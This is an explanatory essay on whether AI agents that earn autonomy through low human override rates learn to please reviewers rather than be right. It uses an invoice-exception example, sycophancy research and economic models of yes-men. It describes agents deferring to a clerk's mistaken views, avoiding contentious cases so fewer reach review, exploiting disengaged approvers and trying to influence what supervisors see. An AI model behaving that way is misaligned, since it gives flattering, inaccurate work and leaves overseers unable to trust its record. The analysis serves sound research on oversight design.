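# When AI agents earn autonomy through human agreement: do they learn to please rather than be right?

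## How an agent's freedom comes to depend on human agreement

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in a working environment, such as reading files, filling in forms, sending messages and moving money. Organisations that deploy agents often have a person check an agent's proposals at first, then check less once the proposals have held up for a while. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes agents that earn wider permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when performance drops. Many such schemes use human agreement as a proxy for reliability, which raises the question of whether they favour agents that are right or agents that propose what their reviewers already think.

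### The clerk and the invoices

Most invoices a company receives match a purchase order and a delivery note, and the accounting system pays them. Accountants call the rest exceptions, and somebody has to work out whether the supplier overcharged or the warehouse miscounted. Suppose an agent examines each exception and proposes paying the invoice, paying a corrected sum, or holding the invoice and querying it. A clerk acts as the *reviewer*, who accepts, corrects or rejects the agent's proposals. A correction or rejection is an *override*. The *override rate* is the share of the agent's reviewed outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the *agreement rate* is the remaining share, which the reviewer accepts unchanged. Business writers also call the agreement rate concurrence, approval or ratification.

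In *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), the market-research firm IDC drafts a message that an agent might send to request more autonomy. In this example, the agent processed 1,240 exceptions over 90 days and the team modified 15, all of them low in value. That is an override rate of 1.2% and an agreement rate of 98.8%. The agent asks to handle routine exceptions on its own. Agreeing would be a *promotion*, which moves the agent to a level where fewer of its actions need human approval. IDC sets other conditions but treats a falling override rate as the main signal.

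How much freedom an agent gains from a promotion depends on the levels available. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role.

| Role of the person | Division of work | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk resolves the exception and asks the agent to find the purchase order |
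| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the person can take over at any point | Clerk and agent split the queue, and the clerk can edit any case |
| Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which suppliers deserve some leniency |
| Approver | The agent turns to the person only when stuck or before consequential actions | The clerk signs off payments above a set sum |
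| Observer | The person reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent settles exceptions and the clerk sees a list |

If a clerk must approve every proposal, the agent stays low on this scale however accurate it is. Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent can work under close supervision and a modest one can run unattended on simple tasks. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy, and the evidence they have is the agreement rate.

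### Acceptance and deference

"Agreement" can mean that the clerk accepts the agent's proposal (acceptance) or that the agent adopts the clerk's view (deference). Suppose the clerk has typed "duplicate, do not pay" on a file, but the delivery notes point to two separate shipments. If the agent proposes rejecting the invoice as a duplicate, it has deferred. The clerk then accepts the proposal, and it looks the same in the log as any other unmodified proposal.

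Deference raises acceptance because people almost never change their answer when an AI agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 lay people make a diagnosis from a short description of symptoms, receive an AI's recommendation, and then decide again. Over 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis 1.2% of the time when the AI had confirmed it and 45.7% of the time when the AI had contradicted it. Their final diagnosis therefore matched the AI's in almost 99% of the confirming trials and fewer than half of the others. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a similar gap in a simpler task, judging whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, where people changed 0.3% of their answers after the AI agreed and 32.7% after it disagreed.

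Professionals also tend to prefer AI advice that agrees with them, though the measured effect can be modest. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock system that recommended where to intercept fleeing suspects. Officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their professional judgment, by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, and explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (2024), Bashkirova and Krpan found that mental-health professionals and psychology students accepted an AI's triage advice more readily when it matched their own first diagnosis.

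Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a promotion record. Suppose the clerk has a firm view on each of the 1,240 exceptions, is wrong about 40 of them, and overrides every proposal that differs from that view. An agent that gets every case right is overridden 40 times, so its agreement rate is 96.8%. Another agent proposes whatever it predicts the clerk will think, and predicts wrongly 15 times. Its agreement rate is 98.8%, but it repeats at least 25 of the clerk's 40 mistakes. If the clerk gave way as often as the lay people did in the diagnosis experiment, the overrides would fall to about 22 and 8, which narrows the gap but still favors the second agent. An agent that defers to the clerk scores better than one that is always right whenever it mispredicts the clerk's view less often than the clerk misjudges the invoices.

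The agent can defer to the clerk only if it can predict what the clerk will decide. It could base that prediction on notes on the file, a history of past overrides, or a question phrased to suggest its answer.

The 40 overridden proposals in that example are *warranted dissent*, which is disagreement with the reviewer when the reviewer is wrong, as opposed to *unwarranted dissent*, when the reviewer is right. An override rate counts both the same way. Promoting agents based on that rate could therefore create *selection pressure*, meaning that one kind of behaviour becomes more common simply because the organisation keeps and extends its use of the agents that score well.

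*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) lists several finer measures than this, including how often the answers people commit to before seeing the AI's advice match it, how often they accept wrong advice, and how often they switch to the AI's answer. The clerk in the example records no answer before seeing the proposal, so nobody can tell afterwards which of these happened.

### What a low override rate can mean

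At least five situations would produce the record of 15 modifications in 1,240.

- The agent is right. A careful clerk, working alone, would have reached the same 1,225 resolutions.
- The agent makes the same mistakes as the clerk. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and they aligned more with AI advice that mirrored their own flawed estimates. Time pressure appeared to weaken the effect, which is the opposite of what one might guess. Deference is one route to such a match. An agent that learned from years of the clerk's past decisions could arrive there without deferring to anyone.
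- The agent persuades. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) ranked stocks before and after seeing an AI's ranking. Those who started furthest from the AI moved towards it most (a correlation of 0.40), even though they rated its advice as less sound. People who start further away also have more room to move, so the correlation overstates persuasion somewhat, but it is odd to see people shift towards advice they think worse of.
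- The agent avoids contentious proposals. It might hand hard exceptions back to the clerk, or suggest "request more information" whenever a dispute looms. The override rate covers only reviewed outputs, and at the approver level the agent itself partly determines what comes up for review.
- Nobody is checking. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at the approver level, together with a worse possibility: that a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, exploits a disengaged approver to gain more autonomy.

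These can occur together in one queue. The clerk might study the large invoices and wave the small ones through.

### When the reviewer's verdict is the standard

The clerk can be wrong about whether ten or twelve pallets arrived. But the tone of a reminder sent under the clerk's name is a matter of taste, so the clerk's judgment is the standard. An agent that learns that the clerk prefers short, dry emails is doing its job, and on such matters the override rate is about as direct a measure of its performance as any.

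*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a user's verifiably false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, a model drops a neutral position and endorses the user's stated opinion as its own.

Much office work falls between fact and taste. For example, a clerk may have a preference about whether to pay a long-standing supplier whose paperwork lacks a signature, but the company may have a rule about it, and an auditor may check the payment. If so, someone other than the clerk sets the standard, and the clerk's acceptance of an agent's decision is weaker evidence that the decision was right than it seems.

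### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a person's view when the facts or sound judgment call for correction. Much of this definition is disputed. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace the word to ancient Athens and argue that it implies calculated insincerity for gain, which presupposes human motives. They identified five ways of measuring sycophancy in language models and found that none assessed how people perceive the behaviour. Without such evidence, they prefer the term "agreeableness bias".

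Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) partly answer that complaint in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They used ratings from 877 people to build a scale for conversations that have no right answer, and the ratings fell into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People can evidently recognise fawning even when there is no right answer to check against. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates fawning from agreement. Agreement is whether a model adopts the user's position, and praise is how favourably the model judges that position or its author. Praise affects an agent's promotion record only if it wins approvals.

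A narrow definition of sycophancy is useful because it can be tested. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts sycophantic agreement only when the model echoes a false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral version of the question, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, think this misses too much. On their test, a response is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed caveat. Telling a writer that an adviser is being too cautious and the draft needs no more work would qualify, even without a false statement of fact. This broader definition loses some precision. When three annotators applied the test to 48 items, their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect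 and 0 is chance.

A model may have good reason to move towards a user's view, because that view can be evidence. A clerk may have spoken to the supplier that morning, so a sensible agent should give the clerk's opinion some weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much more a model shifts when the user holds a view than when an unnamed third party holds it, and counts only the difference as sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is mostly this useful habit of updating, with too much weight on the user's word. If models were seeking approval, they should shift less when the user cannot see the answer. But when the researchers told models that only a private grader would see it, the user's false claim shifted answers by about as much as before.

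Their results also suggest that making a model resist suggestions in general is a poor way to reduce sycophancy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

The motive matters less to the invoice office than the output, since a wrong payment costs the same either way. But it matters a good deal to anyone trying to fix the agent, and the agent's messages may not reveal it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three hypothesised modes of sycophancy that were clearly distinct inside the model, but a classifier using only the text distinguished them with just 57.8% accuracy.

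### How training on preferences works

The agent may already tend to agree with people because of its training. Developers collect *preference data*, records of which of two or more responses people preferred, and use it to train a *reward model* to score new responses as those people would have. They then optimise the language model, adjusting it over many rounds so that its responses earn higher scores. If the people who supplied the preferences liked being agreed with, the scores will tend to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier findings that people and preference models both give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user, even when the user is wrong.

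Promotion is separate from training because it changes what the agent may do without changing the model. But if the vendor used the clerk's log of acceptances and overrides for further training, the clerk's habits would affect how the agent behaves as well as what it is allowed to do.

### Three views of the same record

Those who would promote the invoice agent take its agreement rate nearly at face value. People who know the work reviewed 1,240 proposals and changed 15, and few companies have better evidence of competence. Others expect that rewarding agreement will spoil the agreement rate as evidence, because it will favour agents that say what the clerk thinks and withhold warranted objections. A more sceptical view is that approvals mostly reflect the clerk, especially how closely the clerk checks proposals and how easily a confident one persuades them.

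The risk that an agent learns to please depends on how often clerks are wrong in ways it can predict. If they seldom are, deferring to clerks and aiming for accuracy lead to nearly the same proposals, and the worry about yes-men matters little in practice. The risk also depends on whether the record of agreement affects the agent, through training, through the choice of which agent to keep, or through information about past overrides that the agent can read. If it does not, the agreement rate may mislead the company but cannot change the agent's behaviour.

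The views also lead to different predictions about a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among the items under review to test whether the reviewer catches it. If overrides are rare because the agent is competent and the clerk reviews its work carefully, the clerk should catch most seeded errors. If they are rare because the clerk is inattentive, most seeded errors will pass and the agreement rate will barely move. If the agent is a yes-man, its own mistakes should cluster on the exceptions where the clerk has revealed an opinion and that opinion is wrong.

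## The view that few overrides show an agent can be trusted

A manager considering the invoice agent's request for more autonomy has little evidence besides the override log. The vendor's benchmark scores come from other companies' invoices, and paying an auditor to rework a few hundred exceptions would reduce the savings. The log costs nothing extra, since the clerk had to review the agent's proposals anyway. It covers the company's own suppliers, with their odd discounts and late paperwork, and its corrections come from someone who knows those suppliers. Using the log also keeps people in charge, because the evidence comes from the clerk's judgment and a manager approves the promotion.

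For many exceptions, there is no better answer to compare the agent's with than the one people settle on. If the clerk and the supplier settle a disputed delivery at eleven pallets, nobody will recount them. People also relax their supervision whether or not there is a rule. The engineering blog tianpan.co cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run autonomously about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. A written threshold at least lets somebody check later why an agent was given autonomy.

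Advice like this is now common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that agents earn autonomy instead of receiving it by default. MetaCTO, a software firm, lets an agent act alone once it reaches a threshold the client sets, typically around 95% "alignment" (*How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*). The sample rule on tianpan.co requires an override rate below 3% and an error rate below 0.5%, sustained over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer.

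### IDC's six conditions

IDC gives the fullest business version. An agent must meet six conditions at once before it works alone on any activity:

- It performs above the accuracy thresholds set for that activity.
- The record covers enough real transactions to be statistically significant.
- Nobody made a correction of high or critical severity during the measurement period.
- The audit trail is complete.
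- Every output comes with a rationale and an indication of confidence.
- The request covers only the activity in the record. An agent that did well on standard confidentiality agreements may ask to handle those, but not custom contracts.

IDC's signal for reducing human review varies by business function. In vendor-risk work, the field IDC knows best, the signal is that humans agree with the agent at least 98% of the time over a significant volume, with no high-severity overrides. In finance, it is a sustained low exception rate with no material errors, though IDC gives no percentage. Some functions also need outside evidence. A recruitment agent, for example, needs a falling override rate and an independent audit for bias.

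IDC calls a sustained fall in overrides "the strongest available evidence" for automating an activity, and more reliable than any single measurement of accuracy. This is reasonable because a trend over months is harder to produce by luck than one good test. But the imagined agent with 15 changes in 1,240 cases reports only its rate, so the manager cannot tell whether overrides were falling.

The third condition has a bigger weakness because it counts severe corrections rather than severe errors. If the agent proposes paying a large fraudulent invoice and the clerk accepts, the count stays at zero. IDC also reports no comparison between companies that followed its conditions and companies that did not, so its article gives no evidence that the practice works, though it is good evidence that a prominent adviser recommends it.

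### A promotion rule written as a formula

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) specifies the rule precisely enough to examine. Its agent learns how one professional works and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It starts by observing, then, with a person's permission, drafts in a sandbox where a supervisor reviews everything. At the next level it prepares outputs for real use, each of which needs approval. At the top level it acts alone while a person handles exceptions.

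To decide on a promotion, the system divides the agent's outputs for one skill into consecutive windows of equal size. The correction rate for a window is the number of outputs that needed a human correction, divided by the number of outputs. From the sandbox upwards, a skill rises one level only if all of these hold:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
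3. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer of quality, a set share of the window's outputs score above a threshold.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose the invoice agent's 1,240 exceptions fall into four windows of 310, with 7, 4, 3 and 1 overrides. The correction rate drops from 2.3% in the first window to 0.3% in the last. If the ceiling is 2% and there is no automatic scorer, the agent is eligible and needs only the manager's signature.

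An agent can easily pass the first test by chance when corrections are this rare. If the agent never improved and its 15 overrides fell at random across the four windows, the last window would still have fewer than the first about 43% of the time, and the agent could try again after the next window. A flawless agent, however, could not graduate until somebody had corrected it, because its override rate could not fall below zero. That is easy to fix, but it shows that the test rewards a decline in corrections, which can come from a tiring reviewer as well as an improving agent.

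The system lowers a skill's level without a human decision when the skill's correction rate passes a separate limit, or when the work becomes too different from what the agent has seen before. To move back up, the agent must meet every condition again and get a new authorisation.

The system also stores each correction as a pair, the preferred output and the rejected one, and retrieves relevant pairs when the agent does later work. This changes the agent's behaviour within hours without altering the underlying model. Once enough pairs accumulate, the organisation can use them to train the model itself, and the quality scorer screens out updates that make it worse. Weber and Taneja leave the number of pairs needed to future work. A human correction has a weight of 1, while an automatic judge's comparison has a weight of 0.2 to 0.5. In the pilot's design, a human acceptance also has a weight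 of 1, so an approval given without looking would count as much as a careful correction.

A falling correction rate is harder to interpret when the agent keeps a growing file of the clerk's past corrections. The agent may be learning how to resolve invoices, or it may be learning what this clerk changes. Weber and Taneja want an agent that stays aligned to a specific person's standards, so they partly intend it to learn the clerk's habits. That goal suits questions of taste better than questions with a factual answer.

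The paper's pilot did not test the promotion rule, because no agent rose or fell a level based on its correction rate. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote answers and another scored them on six qualities, including grounding in approved sources and fit with the expert's method. The mean score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved documents, and 0.957 after it had turned the expert's material into structured guidance. The score fell to 0.930 when the topics shifted, then returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. Humans had not yet validated any of these scores, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests.

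### Who may raise a level, and who may lower it

Advocates of earned autonomy tend to make promotion hard and demotion easy. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) also proposes a separate trust level for each skill, with four levels in all. At "shadow", the agent drafts but never executes. At "assist", a person approves every draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person spot-checks a sample. At "full", it acts freely, subject to later audit. A sales agent might be at "full" for qualifying leads but still at "shadow" for negotiating contracts.

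In Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme, only a person may raise a skill's level. A simple rule-following program may lower it after a severe regression, and AI agents have no permission to edit the trust settings. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how ordinary outcomes should move a skill between levels, including what evidence a person should require before raising one. Theirs is a position paper without deployment data.

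*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before an agent's first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with an error rate below a threshold and no critical errors. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. More unusually, a team must also demote an agent when the team no longer has the capacity to check its work properly. This rule takes reviewers' time into account, which an override rate alone does not.

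### What 15 overrides in 1,240 can establish

If exceptions are independent and each has the same chance of being overridden, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's 1.2% override rate is about 0.7% to 2.0%. The whole interval is below the blog's 3% limit, but its upper end only just meets the 2% implied by IDC's 98% concurrence. In practice, overrides can cluster, which makes the true uncertainty wider. For example, one supplier's new invoice format may cause six overrides in a week.

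Rare severe errors are harder to rule out. Even if the clerk catches every severe error and finds none in 1,240 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the office in the example, which handles roughly 5,000 exceptions a year, would have about a dozen severe errors annually. The blog's sample rule has the same problem, since even 500 operations with no errors are compatible with an error rate of 0.6%, above the rule's limit of 0.5%.

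All of these calculations except the last two concern overrides, but the manager wants to know about errors. If every override was warranted, the error rate is the override rate divided by the share of errors the clerk catches. That gives an error rate of 1.3% if the clerk catches 90% of errors, 2.4% if the clerk catches half, and 6% if the clerk catches one in five. The log doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, and ten times as many invoices would only give a more precise estimate of the override rate.

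Regulators of medical tests have long dealt with this problem. When no trustworthy reference exists, a manufacturer may have to compare a new test with an older, fallible one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) tells manufacturers to call the result "agreement" rather than "accuracy", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. It adds that a new test that is better than the old one will agree poorly with it.

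The FDA also discourages relying on overall agreement alone. Suppose 15 of the 1,240 exceptions in the invoice office ought to be held and the clerk catches every one. An agent that always proposes payment would then score 98.8%, the same as in IDC's example. IDC's ban on severe overrides would stop this agent if the 15 invoices were large, but not if they were small.

Reviewing only the cases where humans overrode an agent is not enough to measure its accuracy. According to the FDA, no valid method can estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. Reviewers must also check at least some of the agreed cases against a proper reference.

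A medical pilot in Utah shows how easily those cases are missed. Doctronic, a health technology company, is testing an AI that renews existing prescriptions. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The company also analysed cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* put the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements, but they cannot show how many of the agreed renewals were mistakes. The state has since begun an independent review.

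### When agreement tracks competence

Few overrides are evidence of a competent agent only if the reviewer detects errors and judges independently of the agent, and the agent cannot predict the reviewer's mistakes.

A short piece of arithmetic shows why the reviewer's mistakes matter so much. Take exceptions with two possible answers, pay or hold, and a clerk who overrides every proposal that differs from the clerk's own answer. The agreement rate gains undeserved credit for each case where both are wrong. It unfairly loses credit for each case where only the clerk is wrong. If *r* is the clerk's error rate and *b* is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

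accuracy − agreement rate = *r* − 2*b*

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives this identity for one machine-learning model checked by others, and it also holds for an agent checked by a clerk. The agreement rate is higher than the agent's accuracy when the agent repeats more than half of the clerk's mistakes.

If the agent and the human reviewer make their mistakes independently, they rarely make the same one. The agreement rate then understates the accuracy of any agent that is right more than half the time. This is the best statistical argument for trusting the record, because it makes a 98.8% agreement rate a cautious estimate of the agent's accuracy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* likewise reports that independent errors in the reference labels commonly make an automatic classifier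 look worse than it is, while errors strongly correlated with the classifier's own make it look better.

The table applies the identity to the earlier example, in which the clerk is wrong on 40 of the 1,240 exceptions, and adds an agent that errs independently.

| Agent | Own errors | Errors shared with the clerk | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 96.8% | 100% |
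| Errs independently of the clerk | 25 | 1 | 94.9% | 98.0% |
| Predicts the clerk, and misses 15 times on cases the clerk has right | 55 | 40 | 98.8% | 95.6% |

The least accurate agent has the best record, and it is the only one of the three to reach 98%.

So far we have assumed that the clerk forms a separate opinion on every case. In practice the clerk sees the agent's proposal first, and people seldom revise a judgment that an AI has just confirmed. The FDA warns against judging a new test by a procedure that uses the test's own result, because this inflates agreement. The same problem arises when an agent is judged by the decisions of a clerk who has already read its proposals.

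Hiding the proposal until the clerk has decided would restore some independence, but not all of it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the AI was judged against a human reading of the same image, or the standard could not be determined. An AI and a human will both miss a lesion that does not show on the image, even if they read it independently. One commercial product found 92.3% of lesions in a study that judged it against people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% in another that used separate three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap. In the invoice office, a badly scanned delivery note could mislead both the agent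 and the clerk.

The conditions are most likely to hold when the work has clear, checkable answers, such as whether an amount matches a purchase order, and the agent cannot see the clerk's notes or past overrides. They are least likely to hold when the clerk has strong habits, the evidence is thin and the agent has months of corrections to learn from. Unfortunately, a long record of corrections also makes an agent look ready for promotion.

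### The danger its advocates name

People who recommend promoting agents on a low override rate know that the rate can mislead, and they mostly attribute the problem to the reviewer. Weber and Taneja say a correction rate may be low because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, which they call a known vulnerability. They want organisations to monitor reviewers' engagement and periodically test them with seeded errors. tianpan.co describes supervisors whose attention fades after 90 uneventful days, and recommends planted anomalies and regular competency tests like those airlines give pilots. tianpan.co's *AI Co-Pilot vs. AI Pilot* (2026) treats a flat override rate near zero as a warning that nobody is watching. IDC discusses neither complacency nor sycophancy.

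The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, comes closer to the concern that agents learn to please their reviewers. It too recommends an "earned approach" with human sign-off, and it warns about fatigue and reviewers who defer to the machine. It also tells organisations to watch for agents that try to influence what their supervisors see. That is manipulation, a more extreme behaviour than picking up a reviewer's opinions from past corrections.

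The difference affects which safeguards help. Planted errors expose a clerk who is not looking, but they do much less about an attentive clerk who is firmly mistaken about how a certain supplier bills. That clerk may catch every planted error and still approve each proposal that matches the mistaken belief. The World Economic Forum suggests rotating approvers to counter fatigue. Rotation might work better against deference, since a second clerk may not hold the same belief.

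Other schemes rely less on approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases the level of review on an action's impact and reversibility, so a good record alone does not allow an agent to take irreversible steps. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn autonomy through verified claims and results on a reference test set, and lose it when repeated tests show a decline. This suits software because a program can be run again, unlike a disputed delivery.

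Automatic demotion has the same flaw as promotion when it depends on the correction rate. An agent that makes obvious mistakes will exceed the limit on corrections and lose its autonomy. But an agent that shares the clerk's mistakes won't be corrected for them, and an agent that is right where the clerk is wrong moves closer to the limit each time it objects.

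## The view that rewarding agreement produces yes-men

Companies had this problem with people long before they had it with software. Much office work is hard to measure, so employers rely on a supervisor's opinion of it, which gives employees a reason to agree with the supervisor. The economist Canice Prendergast modeled this incentive in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In the model, the supervisor wants good information and the employee wants to earn more. The employee conforms, even if neither of them is vain or cowardly, because the supervisor can only base pay on an opinion of the work.

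### Paying for closeness to the boss

Robin Hanson, also an economist, explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Applied to the invoice office, it goes like this:

1. A boss needs to know a number, such as the correct sum to pay for a disputed delivery.
2. A worker can investigate and come up with an estimate. Harder work makes the error smaller, so the boss wants to encourage it.
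3. The boss also has an estimate, but a rougher one.
4. Nobody will ever learn the true number. The boss can judge the worker's estimate only by comparing it with the boss's own, and pays more the closer the two are.

This scheme is more sensible than it sounds because paying workers for agreeing with the boss encourages effort. The boss's estimate is rough, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. A careful worker's estimate is close to the truth, so on average it is closer to the boss's than a careless worker's is.

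Rewarding agreement also encourages honesty, provided the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. The worker's best guess at the boss's figure is then their own best estimate of the truth, and reporting a higher or lower figure would, on average, put them further from the boss's.

Then the worker overhears a remark, or finds a sum pencilled on the file. The best guess at the boss's figure now lies between the worker's own estimate and the pencilled sum, so the worker earns more by reporting that guess than by reporting the estimate. The worker also has a new reason to spend working hours finding out what the boss thinks. Hanson points out that the pay scheme may reward this richly, though it's a waste for a boss who wants the right number.

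### The model with numbers

These figures are illustrative and not from Prendergast's paper. Suppose the worker's estimates are typically off by $100 and the boss's by $200, their errors are unrelated, and nobody knew anything about the sum beforehand. In units of $100, the worker's error variance (the average squared error) is 1 and the boss's is 4. The worker then hears the boss's estimate with added noise of variance 1.

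Before hearing anything, the worker reports their own estimate. Its expected squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5 from the boss's figure and 1 from the truth.

Afterwards, the worker has two independent clues to the boss's figure. The error in the worker's own estimate has variance 5, and the error in the overheard figure has variance 1. The best way to combine the clues is to weight each by one over its variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1/5 to 1. The report that comes closest to the boss's figure therefore puts a weight of 5/6 on the overheard figure and 1/6 on the worker's own estimate.

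A worker who cared only about the truth would reverse the weights on the two clues. The overheard figure's error has variance 5, because it includes the boss's error as well as the noise, while the error in the worker's own estimate has variance 1. If the worker's investigation gives $1,000 and the overheard figure is $1,300, the most accurate report is $1,050 and the best-paid one is $1,250.

| Worker's report | Weight on the overheard figure | Expected squared distance from the boss | Expected squared error about the truth | Boss's error variance after using the report |
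|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate only | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Most accurate | 1/6 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Closest to the boss | 5/6 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 3.47 |

The last column assumes that the boss knows how the worker forms the report and combines it optimally with their own estimate. Without a worker, the boss's error variance is 4. An honest worker reduces it to 0.80, but the yes-man reduces it only to 3.47, so the boss gets little from the investigation beyond their own opinion.

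With these numbers, a boss who mistakes the yes-man's report for an honest one would arrive at exactly the same final estimate, but would think it was typically off by about $90 when it is really off by about $190.

The overheard figure also removes most of the reason to work. Suppose the error variance is 4 for a lazy worker and 1 for a diligent one. Without the figure, investigating properly cuts the expected squared distance from the boss's answer from 8 to 5. With it, investigating cuts the distance from 0.89 to 0.83, a gain 54 times smaller. A diligent worker who overhears the figure cuts the distance from 5 to 0.83, whereas even a perfect investigation without it would only cut the distance to 4. Learning what the boss thinks therefore increases agreement more than studying the invoice does.

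To give the most accurate report, a worker would still move a sixth of the way towards the boss's view. So whether a shift is sensible or servile depends on how far the worker moves and how good the boss's information is.

### Weaker incentives and less delegation

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts, accepting less effort from workers in exchange for honesty. In this model, conformity does harm even when workers don't mind risk, whereas economists usually attribute weak incentives to workers' dislike of risky pay.

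Prendergast also expects decisions to be more centralised than they would be if workers had no desire to conform. This fits the example, because a boss who learns little from the worker's report has little to gain by letting the worker decide. When promotion is based on override rates, the company instead treats an agent's agreement with the clerk as a reason to delegate more.

Supervisors may also give better ratings to people they like. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that this favouritism weakens incentives and puts people in the wrong jobs. They expect firms to respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, tying wages to jobs, and following bureaucratic procedures even where these are known to give inefficient results. They warn that having someone higher up check the supervisor's decisions can create yes-men too. If a director judges a supervisor's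 ratings against the director's own impressions, the supervisor will learn to rate people as the director would.

Promotion rules for agents contain some of this bureaucracy. HAIF's minimum number of work cycles, for example, stops a manager from promoting a favourite agent after one good week. But such rules still rely on a number calculated from the clerk's acceptances, so applying them strictly can't remove the clerk's preferences from that number. And if the manager audits the clerk by checking whether each override matches the manager's own opinion, the clerk may become the yes-man.

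Competition can make yes-man behaviour worse. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modelled employees who gather private information for an investment decision and compete in a tournament, where rewards depend on who ranks highest. Some became yes-men whose decisions agreed too much with preconceived notions. Individual contracts eased the problem, as did a closer link between the uncertainties the employees faced. If the result carries over, a company that trials several invoice agents and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate takes a bigger risk than one that sets a fixed threshold for each agent. A threshold of 98% can still be a problem if an accurate agent can't reach it.

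### Can a better contract restore honesty?

Christian Ewerhart and Patrick Schmitz dispute the trade-off between effort and honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), they show that an optimally designed contract, called an integrity contract, gets the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. The firm then does as well as it would without the trade-off. This is a serious objection because it means that yes-men result from crudely paying for agreement and are not inevitable whenever a fallible boss judges workers.

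The worked example can show why such a contract is possible, although this scheme is an illustration and not the one in their paper. Suppose the boss asks for the worker's own estimate and for whatever the worker has heard about the boss's view. The boss then blends the two numbers, using weights of 1/6 and 5/6, and pays according to how close the blend comes to the boss's own figure. The worker no longer has any reason to shade the estimate, because the blend already moves it toward the boss's view. The boss gets both the worker's honest estimate and the answer that pays the worker best.

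The scheme has weaknesses. The boss needs to know how large everyone's errors are to set the weights. The worker has no incentive to lie, but no incentive to be honest either, because the worker could distort both numbers in ways that leave the blend unchanged. Since careful work improves the blend so little, pay would have to respond to closeness 54 times as strongly to motivate the worker as much as before.

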